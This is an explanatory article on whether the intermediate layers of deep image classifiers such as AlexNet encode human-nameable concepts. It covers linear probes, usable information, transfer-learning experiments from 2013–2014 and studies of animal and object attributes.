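# How well the intermediate layers of deep image networks represent human concepts

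## Layers, concepts and linear probes

A deep image network is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns an answer about it, most often the name of the main object. It does this in a series of steps called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Engineers train the network by running many labelled pictures through it and adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are mostly right. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly found that the intermediate layers compute more than the labels require. For example, researchers can often tell from the middle layers of a network trained only to name objects whether a picture contains stripes, wood or eyeglasses.

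People who want to explain a network's behaviour in human terms often use concept vectors. A concept vector is a direction in the space of one layer's activations that represents a property such as "striped". Anyone computing one must first choose a layer. Three claims bear on that choice: that one can read the concept from the layer, that one can read it better there than at other layers, and that the network uses it there. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one can leave the other two unsettled.

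### One image through AlexNet

Much of the early evidence comes from AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled web images, to recognise 1,000 classes of object. It has eight layers with weights: five convolutional layers, which later authors call conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected layers, which they call fc6 to fc8.

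A colour image enters as a grid of 227 × 227 pixels with three values each, 154,587 numbers in all. (Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote 224, but as Henry (2025) notes, the arithmetic of the first layer then gives 54.25 positions per row, and the usual view is that 224 was a slip.)

Conv1 applies 96 filters to this grid. Each filter is a block of 363 weights, covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds the products and a constant. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), then replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is called an activation, and it is high where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. The network repeats this calculation at four-pixel steps across and down the image, so each filter produces a 55 × 55 map of activations, also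 called a channel. After training, the filters respond to edges at particular angles, fine gratings and blobs of colour, as *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates.

The network then pools each map by sliding a 3 × 3 window over it in steps of two and keeping only the largest activation in each window, which shrinks the map to 27 × 27. The pooled map still shows that an edge was present in a neighbourhood, but its position is less exact. Conv2 applies its own filters to the pooled conv1 maps, so it responds to combinations of edges and colours, and the later convolutional layers build on earlier ones in the same way.

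| Layer | Operation | Activations | Width of image patch behind one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 | 11 pixels |
| conv2 | pooling, then 256 filters of 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 | 51 pixels |
| conv3 | pooling, then 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 99 pixels |
| conv4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 131 pixels |
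| conv5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 163 pixels |
| fc6 | pooling, then 4,096 units | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | whole image |

The patch sizes in the last column follow from the filter sizes and step lengths, and they limit which concepts a single activation can represent. An activation in conv1 depends on 11 × 11 pixels, which is enough for an edge or a colour but far too few for a bed. By conv5, the patch covers about half the area of the image.

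In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every number in the previous layer. Fc6 computes 4,096 weighted sums of the 9,216 numbers left after the last pooling step and again applies ReLU to each sum. Fc7 does the same with the output of fc6. Fc8 computes one score for each of the 1,000 classes. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

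Fc8 is the output layer and the seven before it are hidden layers. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that they are called hidden because the training data specify what the output layer should produce for each image, but not what the other layers should produce. Fc7, the last hidden layer, has often served as the standard description of an image in other applications. The intermediate layers are conv1 to fc6, though some authors also include fc7. A "unit" is a single neuron or, in a convolutional layer, a whole filter with its map. The same vocabulary applies to newer and much deeper networks, including vision transformers, which replace most of the convolutions with a different kind of block.

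### Classes and concepts

A class is one of the answers the training task allows, and AlexNet has 1,000 of them. A concept is any property that people can name and recognise in pictures, such as a colour, a texture, a part or an object. AlexNet's classes include "zebra" but not "striped", and its training labels don't mark which pictures contain stripes, even though stripes help in recognising a zebra. Which concepts are also classes depends on the network and its task, and a different network could be trained with "striped" as a class.

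Researchers therefore need examples from outside the training labels to look for a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines a concept by a set of pictures that show it, and in some of the paper's experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. Other researchers use datasets with attributes, which are yes-or-no labels that people have given to every image or category for properties such as "wearing a hat".

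*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) sorts methods for finding concepts in networks by whether they look in single units or across a whole layer. Searching one unit at a time can miss a concept that is spread over hundreds of units, each only loosely related to it, even when the concept is easy to recover from the whole layer.

### The linear probe

The usual instrument for a whole layer is the linear probe. One freezes the network, runs labelled images through it, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier to them. For a yes-or-no concept the probe computes

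p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h(x) is the list of activations that image x produces at the layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To compute w · h(x), we multiply each activation by its weight and add the results. The function σ then converts w · h(x) + b into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe outputs "yes" when w · h(x) + b is above zero. This rule divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and can be used as a concept vector.

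Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use the multiclass version, with softmax in place of σ, and compare their probes to thermometers at different points of the network. Fitting a probe means choosing w and b so that it gives high probability to the correct labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. This problem is convex, so every local optimum is global. Alain and Bengio mostly predict the classes of the original task, but they note that probes can be fitted to any other set of labels.

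The probe is linear so that its success depends on what the layer already represents. It can only compute a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A large enough network could learn to detect stripes from the raw pixels by itself, so its success as a probe would reveal little about the layer.

A probe can fit its training images by memorising their labels. With the 4,096 activations of fc7, a flat boundary can split almost any set of up to 4,097 images into any two groups, even if the labels are random. The figure to report is therefore accuracy on held-out images, the share of correct answers on images not used to fit the probe. A concept is readable from a layer when a probe predicts it on held-out images better than chance.

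Layer size also complicates comparisons. A probe on the full output of conv1 needs 290,400 weights and a probe on fc7 needs 4,096, so with few labelled images the early layer is at a disadvantage that has little to do with its content. Alain and Bengio reduce large layers by averaging each map to one number or by keeping a random subset of the activations, but both methods also bias the comparison. When they kept 1,000 activations per layer in one network, they acknowledged that a layer with only 4,000 activations had an unfair advantage over one with 426,320.

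Accuracy can also be misleading when a concept is rare. If 5% of the pictures show eyeglasses, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the probe's threshold for "yes" is lowered, the curve plots the share of images with the concept that are labeled "yes" against the share of images without it that are labeled "yes". The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting half. Suppose two images with eyeglasses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the concept is.

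Neither measure shows whether the network uses the concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter point out that researchers fit the probe separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation that plays no part in the network's output. To show that the network uses a concept at a layer, researchers have to change the concept's representation there and see whether the output changes.

### Information and readability

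Each layer in a chain like AlexNet takes its whole input from the layer before, and this sets a limit. Information theory measures what one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information I, in bits; for a yes-or-no concept that occurs in half the images, the most there can be is one bit. The *data processing inequality* states that if Z is computed from Y and Y from X, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). For a concept C, an image x and successive layers h₁ and h₂ it follows that

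I(C; x) ≥ I(C; h₁) ≥ I(C; h₂).

Later layers can lose information about a concept but cannot add any. ReLU loses information by turning every negative sum into zero, and 3×3 max pooling loses it by keeping only the largest of the nine numbers in each window.

The amount of information in a layer is a poor guide to where a concept is best found, because by that measure the raw pixels would always be the best place to look. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help someone standing in front of the lion. The layers of a classifier lose information while rearranging what remains into a form that the last, linear step can use.

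Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They fix a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(C | h) be the lowest average surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) that any member of V can reach when it has h to go on, and let H_V(C | ∅) be the same without h. The usable information is the difference:

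I_V(h → C) = H_V(C | ∅) − H_V(C | h).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is restricted, computation can increase usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use almost none of it until someone decodes the message. The information a linear probe can read from a layer is usable information in this sense, so it may rise from one layer to the next while mutual information stays level or falls.

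### A network with two inputs

A very small network shows both movements. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The two hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1),

and the output is h₁ − h₂. The output equals 1 when at least one input is 1, and that is the network's task. The concept to look for is a different one, "exactly one input is 1".

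| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output h₁ − h₂ | Concept | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

A linear probe on the input computes a score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "yes" when the score is positive. For any choice of weights, s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1). To get all four cases right, the left side would have to be positive and the right side zero or negative, which is impossible. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 75%, which the rule "yes if a + b is above 0.5" reaches by failing only on (1, 1).

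On the hidden layer, the probe h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 in exactly the two cases where the concept is present, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four cases correctly. At the output, three of the four cases have the same value, 1, so no probe of any kind can separate (1, 1) from the other two. The best probe there outputs "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0, which is right in 75% of cases.

| | Input | Hidden layer | Output |
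|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the concept | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Best area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Information usable by a linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |

The two figures of 75% have different causes. The input contains all the information, but in a form that a linear probe cannot use, while the output has lost most of it. Accuracy is the same in both places, but the area under the curve differs, because no direction at the input ranks the cases better than chance. A probe fitted in the usual way would miss the 75% rule at the input and assign a probability of one half to all four cases, much as the linear model in *Deep Feedforward Networks* does on the same problem.

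That chapter also describes a network with the same two hidden units but with the output h₁ − 2h₂, so the concept itself is the task. In that network the concept is as readable at the output as in the hidden layer. The layer where a concept is most readable therefore depends on how the concept relates to the network's task. As Alain and Bengio observe, training directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, but it does not do this for a concept outside the labels. The earlier two-input network is an example in which such a concept is most readable in the middle. Only experiments can show whether stripes or eyeglasses behave this way in a network with millions of weights.

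## 2013–2014: Features of one classifier reused for other tasks

The first experiments addressed a shortage of training pictures. Many recognition problems had at most a few thousand, and a network as large as AlexNet, with about 60 million weights, tends to memorise a set that small. In 2013 several groups therefore froze a network trained on ImageNet and used pictures from other datasets to fit what were in effect linear probes to a late layer. They were more interested in building better classifiers than in what the layers represented, but their scores were early evidence of how much information beyond the training labels can be read from a network.

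### Late layers against hand-made features

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained their own copy of AlexNet and used its activations at conv5, fc6 and fc7 to describe pictures from four other collections. They skipped the layers before conv5 because they assumed, without testing it, that those layers held little semantic content. They classified the pictures with logistic regression, the probe described above, and with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which also draws a flat boundary but chooses the one with the widest margin between the two groups. They compared the activations with hand-made features, which are formulas designed by engineers. Many of these formulas summarise the directions of edges in small patches of the picture.

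| Dataset | Task | Hand-made features | AlexNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | Object categories, 30 training pictures each | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 200 bird species | 56.8% | 58.8%, or 65.0% with a part detector |
| SUN-397 | 397 kinds of scene | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| Office | Objects: train on Amazon product photos, test on webcam photos | 11.1% | 53.9% |

These figures are now outdated as measures of what computers can recognise, but they mattered then because a linear classifier on one network's activations beat systems that combined several kinds of hand-made feature. The last hidden layer (fc7) had no clear advantage over the layer before it (fc6). On Caltech-101, the SVM's accuracy was 77.1% at conv5, 84.8% at fc6 and 83.2% at fc7. On SUN-397, logistic regression's accuracy at fc6 and fc7 differed by at most 0.1 points.

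Donahue and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar pictures close together. Indoor and outdoor scenes formed separate clusters at fc6 but not at the first pooling layer. No training label mentions indoors or outdoors. Donahue and colleagues received the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award in 2024.

Some of this success may have had little to do with ImageNet. A footnote in *DeCAF* reports, without figures, that features from the same network with random weights performed about as well as traditional hand-made ones. A respectable score alone therefore does not show that training put the information there. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a different control with a modified AlexNet. Trained from scratch on Caltech-101, their network reached 46.5% accuracy.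 With its first seven layers trained on ImageNet and then frozen, it reached 86.5%. Before training on ImageNet, they removed the 44 training pictures that also appear in Caltech-101.

Another worry was that the probed concepts overlapped with the classes the network was trained on. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 120 breeds of dog and 59 species of bird, so a probe for "dog" could simply add up evidence for the breeds. Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Learning and Transferring Mid-Level Image Representations using Convolutional Neural Networks*, using PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. They froze every layer up to fc7 (all of which they call "mid-level", a broader use than the one here) and trained two new layers on top. This beat a network trained on PASCAL alone by nearly 8 points. When they replaced the 1,000 source classes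 with 1,000 drawn at random from the 22,000 in the full ImageNet, the score fell only slightly, even though the new source set also had a quarter fewer pictures. Adding 512 classes related to the PASCAL objects raised the score. Overlap therefore helped, but it does not account for most of the benefit.

### Accuracy from conv1 to fc7

Zeiler and Fergus fitted SVMs at most layers of their network. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik did the same for AlexNet on PASCAL VOC 2007 in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014). They reported mean average precision. For each class, they ranked the test pictures by score. At each picture that contained the object, they calculated the share of pictures containing it, from the top of the ranking down to and including that picture. They averaged these shares for each class, then averaged the results over the 20 classes.

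| Layer | Caltech-101, accuracy | Caltech-256, accuracy | PASCAL VOC 2007, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 44.8% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| conv2 | 66.2% | 39.6% | 45.1% |
| conv3 | 72.3% | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| conv4 | 76.6% | 51.3% | 54.2% |
| conv5 | 86.2% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| fc6 | not tested | not tested | 72.1% |
| fc7 | 85.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% |

Object categories become steadily easier to identify from the features as depth increases, at least up to conv5. This is expected of a network that learned to separate objects, since the targets are also objects, and it is little evidence about how well the layers represent colours or textures.

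The scores for the early layers also depend on how one presents the activations to the classifier. Agrawal and colleagues reduced each filter's map to its largest value, which discards all information about position. Despite this loss, the score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% at conv3 and from 54.5% to 57.0% at conv4. At conv5 it fell from 65.6% to 62.5%. The layers still rank in the same order, but the gap between conv4 and conv5 shrinks from about 11 points to under 6.

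Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on the new task and letting the weights change. They measured how selectively each filter responded to particular object classes, and found that fine-tuning changed this notably only in fc6 and fc7. Fine-tuning just those two layers gave 53.3% on PASCAL object detection, against 54.1% for fine-tuning the whole network, so the convolutional layers worked almost as well without further training. With about three times as much training data, the difference grew to 56.0% against 59.2%.

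### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tried to find where in a network the features stop being general and become specific to the classes it was trained on. They called a layer's features general to the extent that a network for another task can use them.

1. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 pictures, and trained one AlexNet on each half. The network trained and tested on B was right 62.5% of the time.
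2. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the A network into a new network and froze them. They gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those on B. They called the result AnB, so A3B has three layers from A.
3. As a control they built BnB in the same way, but with the frozen layers copied from the B network.
4. They repeated both procedures without freezing, so that the copied layers could adapt during training.

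BnB is the control, and its frozen layers come from a network already trained on task B, so upper layers that work well with them must exist. If BnB still falls short of 62.5%, the frozen features cannot be the cause, and the new training must have failed to find those upper layers again. Any further loss of accuracy in AnB comes from features that suit A better than B.

Yosinski and colleagues plotted the accuracies instead of listing them. The pattern relative to the 62.5% baseline was this:

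| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from B (control) | Copied from A | Main cause of the loss in AnB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no loss | almost no loss | – |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss | severed layers |
| 4 or 5 | largest loss | clear loss | severed layers |
| 6 | almost no loss | clear loss | features specific to A |
| 7 | almost no loss | about 8 points | features specific to A |

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the unexpected loss in the control to "fragile co-adaptation". They argue that units in neighbouring layers had developed together and depended on each other in ways that training could not rediscover once the layers on one side were fixed. The problem was worst in the middle of the network. Near the output, only one or two layers had to be relearned, which was easy.

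To test less similar tasks, they made another split, into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural ones. The loss at n = 7 was 25 points instead of 8, but copied layers still did better than random ones. With three or more random layers at the bottom, accuracy dropped almost to chance, though the run with three random layers never converged, so this partly reflects a failure of training. This drop is hard to reconcile with the footnote in *DeCAF*, but the set-ups differ. Donahue and colleagues only fitted a classifier to the random features and trained no further layers on them.

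The best results came from networks that started with layers copied from A and then trained all their layers on B. They beat the baseline by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. Networks that started with layers from B gained almost nothing from the same extra training. Some benefit of having learned from A's pictures therefore lasted through 450,000 further training steps.

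Early layers have the most general features, but this doesn't show that they are the right place for concept vectors, because the experiment doesn't measure how well a linear probe can read concepts from a layer. When n = 1, seven trained layers follow the copied one, and they can compute far more from edges and blobs of colour than a linear probe can. Layer 1 therefore transfers almost perfectly between the halves of ImageNet, while a linear classifier on layer 1 reaches only 44.8% on Caltech-101. In the terms of the previous section, the two experiments allow very different families of predictor. The dip at layers 4 and 5 doesn't count against those layers either, because it arises from cutting the network apart and retraining it, and a probe leaves the network whole.

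### Tasks further from ImageNet

*Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues, 2014) made the widest comparison of the period using linear classifiers on frozen layers. It ordered 17 tasks by their distance from ImageNet classification. From nearest to farthest, they were recognising objects and scenes, recognising attributes, making fine distinctions such as bird species, recognising actions and interactions such as riding a horse, and finding other pictures of the same building or sculpture.

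The best layer of AlexNet tended to be earlier for tasks further from ImageNet. The output layer, fc8, did best on PASCAL objects, all of which have counterparts among the ImageNet classes. Fc7 did best on object attributes and indoor scenes, and fc6 did best on the other tasks. Azizpour and colleagues recommend fc6 when the task is unknown. In their final settings for each task, five retrieval tasks used the last convolutional layer with pooling, and no task used an earlier layer.

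Three things weaken the pattern as a rule for choosing a layer. First, Azizpour and colleagues ordered the tasks by argument rather than measurement. They placed attributes close to ImageNet because attributes such as "four-legged" group its classes together, but they concede that an attribute can fall anywhere on the scale and that "wearing glasses" might belong at the far end. Second, the best layer varies with the network. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) used OverFeat, a larger relative of AlexNet, on the same PASCAL pictures and found that the score peaked at the first fully connected layer and declined over the last two. Third, few studies looked at the early layers. In *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017) remark that most work of this kind took its features from a single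 layer near the output, and that nobody had yet made good use of what the convolutional layers encode.

The training labels also mattered. Azizpour and colleagues compared fc6 in two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other on Places, 3.5 million pictures labelled by scene type.

| Target task | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 64.9 | 69.3 |
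| Object attributes | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| Human attributes | 73.8 | 68.0 |
| Bird species | 62.7 | 42.2 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 78.4 | 49.9 |

Object attributes were almost as readable from a network trained on scenes, but cat and dog breeds were far less readable. The best layer may also depend on the training labels. For indoor scenes, the best layer in the ImageNet network was fc7, but the final settings use the output layer of a network trained on both collections, whose classes include scenes. Azizpour and colleagues tuned several settings together, so this comparison suggests an effect of the labels but doesn't isolate it. It agrees with the two-input example, where the most readable layer for a concept depended on whether that concept was the training task.

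### From useful features to named concepts

A good transfer score shows that some weighted sum of a layer's activations separates the new classes, but not that the layer represents properties people would name. Suppose we rotate a layer's activation space, replacing each list of activations h with Rh and the probe's weights w with Rw. Rotations preserve dot products, so (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h, and the probe's outputs stay the same even though each unit is now a mixture of all the old ones. Transfer scores are therefore the same whether single units represent concepts or mixtures of them.

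Agrawal and colleagues ranked the 256 filters of conv5 by their weight in a classifier for each PASCAL object class, then counted how many it took to reach 90% of the score obtained with all of them. Fifteen were enough for "person", but "cow" and "sofa" needed 100, and most classes needed 30 or more. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close to detecting them alone, so features can be useful for recognizing a class even when no single one represents it.

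Predicting attributes is a more direct test of whether a layer represents human concepts. Razavian and colleagues fitted linear SVMs to the first fully connected layer of OverFeat for 64 object attributes, including "has head" and "is furry". The average area under the ROC curve was 0.915, against 0.737 for the best earlier method they list. For nine attributes of people, mean average precision was 73.0%, against 69.9% for a method that was also given labelled body parts. Results varied by attribute, from 95.3% for long trousers to only 42.5% for glasses. For glasses, random ranking gives 22.0%, and an older method based on body parts had reached 55.6%. Glasses may have scored low because they cover few pixels in a picture of a whole person.

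A probe for "has head" can score well by adding up evidence for dogs, horses and people, without any representation of heads. Testing the probe on categories absent from its training pictures can check for this. On the object attributes, the probes scored 93.7 on familiar categories and 84.9 on new ones, where an earlier method scored 90.2. The probes had evidently learned something that carries over to new categories, but part of their success seems to have come from recognising the object. Studies from 2014 and 2015 examined named attributes in more detail.

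A layer can also contain much information that its training task does not obviously need. In *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues used linear regressions on the activations of AlexNet's fc6 layer to predict the positions of eyes, noses and chins in photographs of faces. They also predicted the colour of each pixel well enough to rebuild a rough copy of the picture. They then fitted directions for gender, glasses and head pose, which were early examples of concept vectors. To display a direction w, they removed the component along w from a face's activations, added λw for various values of λ, and used the colour regressions to turn the altered activations back into a picture. In the resulting pictures, glasses appeared or faded and heads turned.

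Razavian and colleagues warn against reading much into these pictures, and the algebra supports their warning. The step from activations to colours is linear, so moving along w adds the same pattern to every face, varying only in strength. The pictures show which pixels are associated with the label "glasses" on average. The layers after fc6 are not used to produce them, so the experiment cannot show whether the network's class scores depend on any of these directions.

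## 2014–2015: Semantic attributes found inside object classifiers

The transfer experiments used attributes mainly as another test of whether a network's features were useful. In 2014 and 2015, two groups searched for named attributes inside AlexNets trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. Ozeki and Okatani (2014), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-Level Attributes*, mainly looked for single units that respond to an attribute. Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship Between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, fitted probes to all the layers at once and then switched off the activations that the probes had selected. Both groups concluded that the networks learn attributes they were not trained to recognise. The main doubt is that many attributes are associated with particular kinds of object, so a probe may predict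 an attribute using only features that identify the object.

### Single units for 85 animal attributes

Ozeki and Okatani used Animals with Attributes, which contains more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) introduced it in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, along with a table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. Some attributes are visible, such as "stripes" and "furry", and others are not, such as "smart" and "smelly". Ozeki and Okatani used a yes-or-no version of the table. Its labels apply to whole categories, so every picture of a tiger counts as striped, even if the stripes can't be seen.

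They ran the pictures through the network behind the DeCAF features and recorded each unit's sum before ReLU removes the negative values. For each unit and attribute they drew two histograms of these sums, one for pictures with the attribute and one for pictures without it, and scaled both to an area of 1. Their measure is the area where the histograms p and q overlap:

s = ∫ min(p(r), q(r)) dr.

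If s is 0, the unit separates the two groups perfectly, and if s is 1, the histograms are identical. The best rule based on one unit is to answer "yes" wherever p is higher than q. When both groups count equally, this rule's accuracy is 1 − s/2.

For each attribute, Ozeki and Okatani reported the fc7 unit with the lowest s. They also trained a linear SVM on all 4,096 fc7 units, using pictures of 40 animals, and tested it on pictures of the other ten.

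| Attribute | s for the best unit | 1 − s/2 | Accuracy of the SVM on new animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| skimmer (a way of feeding) | 0.145 | 93% | 94.1% |
| hands | 0.286 | 86% | 96.1% |
| stripes | 0.363 | 82% | 88.1% |
| blue | 0.386 | 81% | 84.7% |
| furry | 0.501 | 75% | 80.4% |
| spots | 0.742 | 63% | 52.7% |
| smart | 0.752 | 62% | 67.5% |
| smelly | 0.756 | 62% | 59.4% |
| black | 0.774 | 61% | 59.3% |

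Visible attributes mostly rank above invisible ones, as expected if the units respond to what is in the picture. "Skimmer" and "plankton", which describe feeding, are invisible attributes but tie for the highest score. Only animals that live in water have these labels, so Ozeki and Okatani suggest that a unit could predict them by detecting blue or the sea.

The single-unit scores are somewhat inflated because Ozeki and Okatani chose the best of 4,096 units and scored it on the same pictures. The labels never vary within a category, so the 30,000 pictures amount to only 50 independent cases. Some units will partly match almost any division of 50 animals into two groups, so part of the 62% for "smelly" may be due to chance.

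The pictures that a unit responds to most strongly are more informative than its score. For three attributes, Ozeki and Okatani randomly sampled pictures from the 0.5% with the highest values for the chosen unit. The pictures for "stripes" showed zebras, raccoons, tigers and skunks, which have little else in common. The unit for "blue" responded to photographs of killer whales that contain a lot of blue. These responses count as mistakes in the table because killer whales don't have the label "blue", but the unit matched the photographs better than the labels did.

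The SVM scored above 90% on fourteen attributes, with its highest accuracy, 99.9%, on "flys", "red" and "desert". But none of the ten test animals flies, so a classifier that always answered "no" would do just as well on "flys". The 88.1% for "stripes" is hard to interpret because Ozeki and Okatani don't report how many of the test animals have each attribute.

### How the scores change with depth

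Ozeki and Okatani repeated the single-unit search in seven places, from the first convolutional layer to fc7. In the convolutional layers they reduced each filter's map to its largest value. They plotted 1 − s, so higher is better, and found a few typical curves:

- For "hands", the score rises steeply with depth.
- For "blue", it is already high in the early layers and stays high.
- "Stripes" lies between these two.
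- For "smart" and "smelly", it is low throughout.

None of the 85 attributes became harder to predict from deeper layers, but later studies of face recognition networks found some attributes that did. Ozeki and Okatani argue that colours are simple enough for early layers to extract, while body parts need more computation.

This is weak evidence for choosing a late layer, because the comparison favours late layers. The first layer has only 96 filters, while fc7 has 4,096 units, so the search has far more chances to find a good match in fc7. A search of single units also misses any concept that is spread over many filters. The SVM can combine units, but Ozeki and Okatani fitted it only to fc7.

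### Recognising animals without example pictures

Ozeki and Okatani suspected that fc7 also contains useful properties that no word describes. They tested this with zero-shot recognition, in which a system must name categories for which it has no example pictures. Their method had three steps:

1. For a test picture with activations r₁ to r₄₀₉₆, they computed its distance from each of the 40 known animals. For animal j this was dⱼ = Σᵢ (rᵢ − NNⱼ(rᵢ))², where NNⱼ(rᵢ) is the closest value that unit i takes in any picture of that animal.
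2. They converted the distances into similarities, 1/dⱼ.
3. They compared these 40 similarities with a table in which people had rated how similar each of the ten new animals is to each known one, and chose the new animal that matched best.

This method was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An earlier method that used the same table of ratings with hand-made features reached 46.94%. Ozeki and Okatani say in a footnote that the comparison might be unfair, since the earlier method should also work with network activations.

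The test was also not fully "zero-shot", because the network had already learned to recognise six of the ten animals from labelled pictures. Xian, Lampert and colleagues pointed out in *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) that the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Xian and colleagues proposed test categories outside those classes. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) confirms that accuracy falls considerably on such test sets.

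The experiment shows that pictures of similar animals have similar activations in fc7, which one would expect from a network that learned to classify animals. It doesn't measure how well fc7 represents attributes people can name.

### A sparse probe on every layer

Escorcia and colleagues used labels for individual pictures. Russakovsky and Li (2010) had collected these labels for *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets*. They cover 25 attributes (colours, textures, patterns and shapes) in 9,600 pictures, 25 from each of 384 ImageNet categories. According to ImageNet's (2010) notes on the labels, workers saw only the part of the picture around the object. For a colour, they judged whether it covered at least a quarter of the object. Three workers judged each picture, a fourth judged the disputed ones, and a label counted only if three agreed.

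For each picture, Escorcia and colleagues joined the activations of all eight layers into one list of about 660,000 numbers. For each attribute they then chose weights w to minimise

Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − lᵢ)², subject to Σₖ |wₖ| ≤ μ.

Here xᵢ is the list of activations for picture i, and lᵢ is 1 if the picture has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The limit μ on the total size of the weights makes most of them exactly zero. Escorcia and colleagues call the activations with non-zero weights "attribute-centric nodes". A node in a convolutional layer is one filter's activation at one position, so it is much narrower than a "unit" in Ozeki and Okatani's study.

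With μ at 200, the fit selected about 1.2% of the activations and reproduced the labels almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that the network represents the attributes, because about 7,900 adjustable weights can fit the labels of 9,600 pictures well even if it doesn't. With μ at 10, the area under the ROC curve was 51%, which Escorcia and colleagues call "quite high", although chance is 50%.

The held-out results are better evidence. Escorcia and colleagues followed the test protocol of Russakovsky and Li, which keeps all the pictures of a category together, so that the probe is tested on categories it was not fitted to. On 20 of the attributes the mean area was 89.0%, against 80.8% for Russakovsky and Li's classifier with hand-made features. On all 25 they also compared their sparse probe with linear SVMs on single layers:

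| Attributes | All layers, sparse probe | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 colours | 90.5% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| 8 textures | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| 2 patterns | 86.7% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 4 shapes | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
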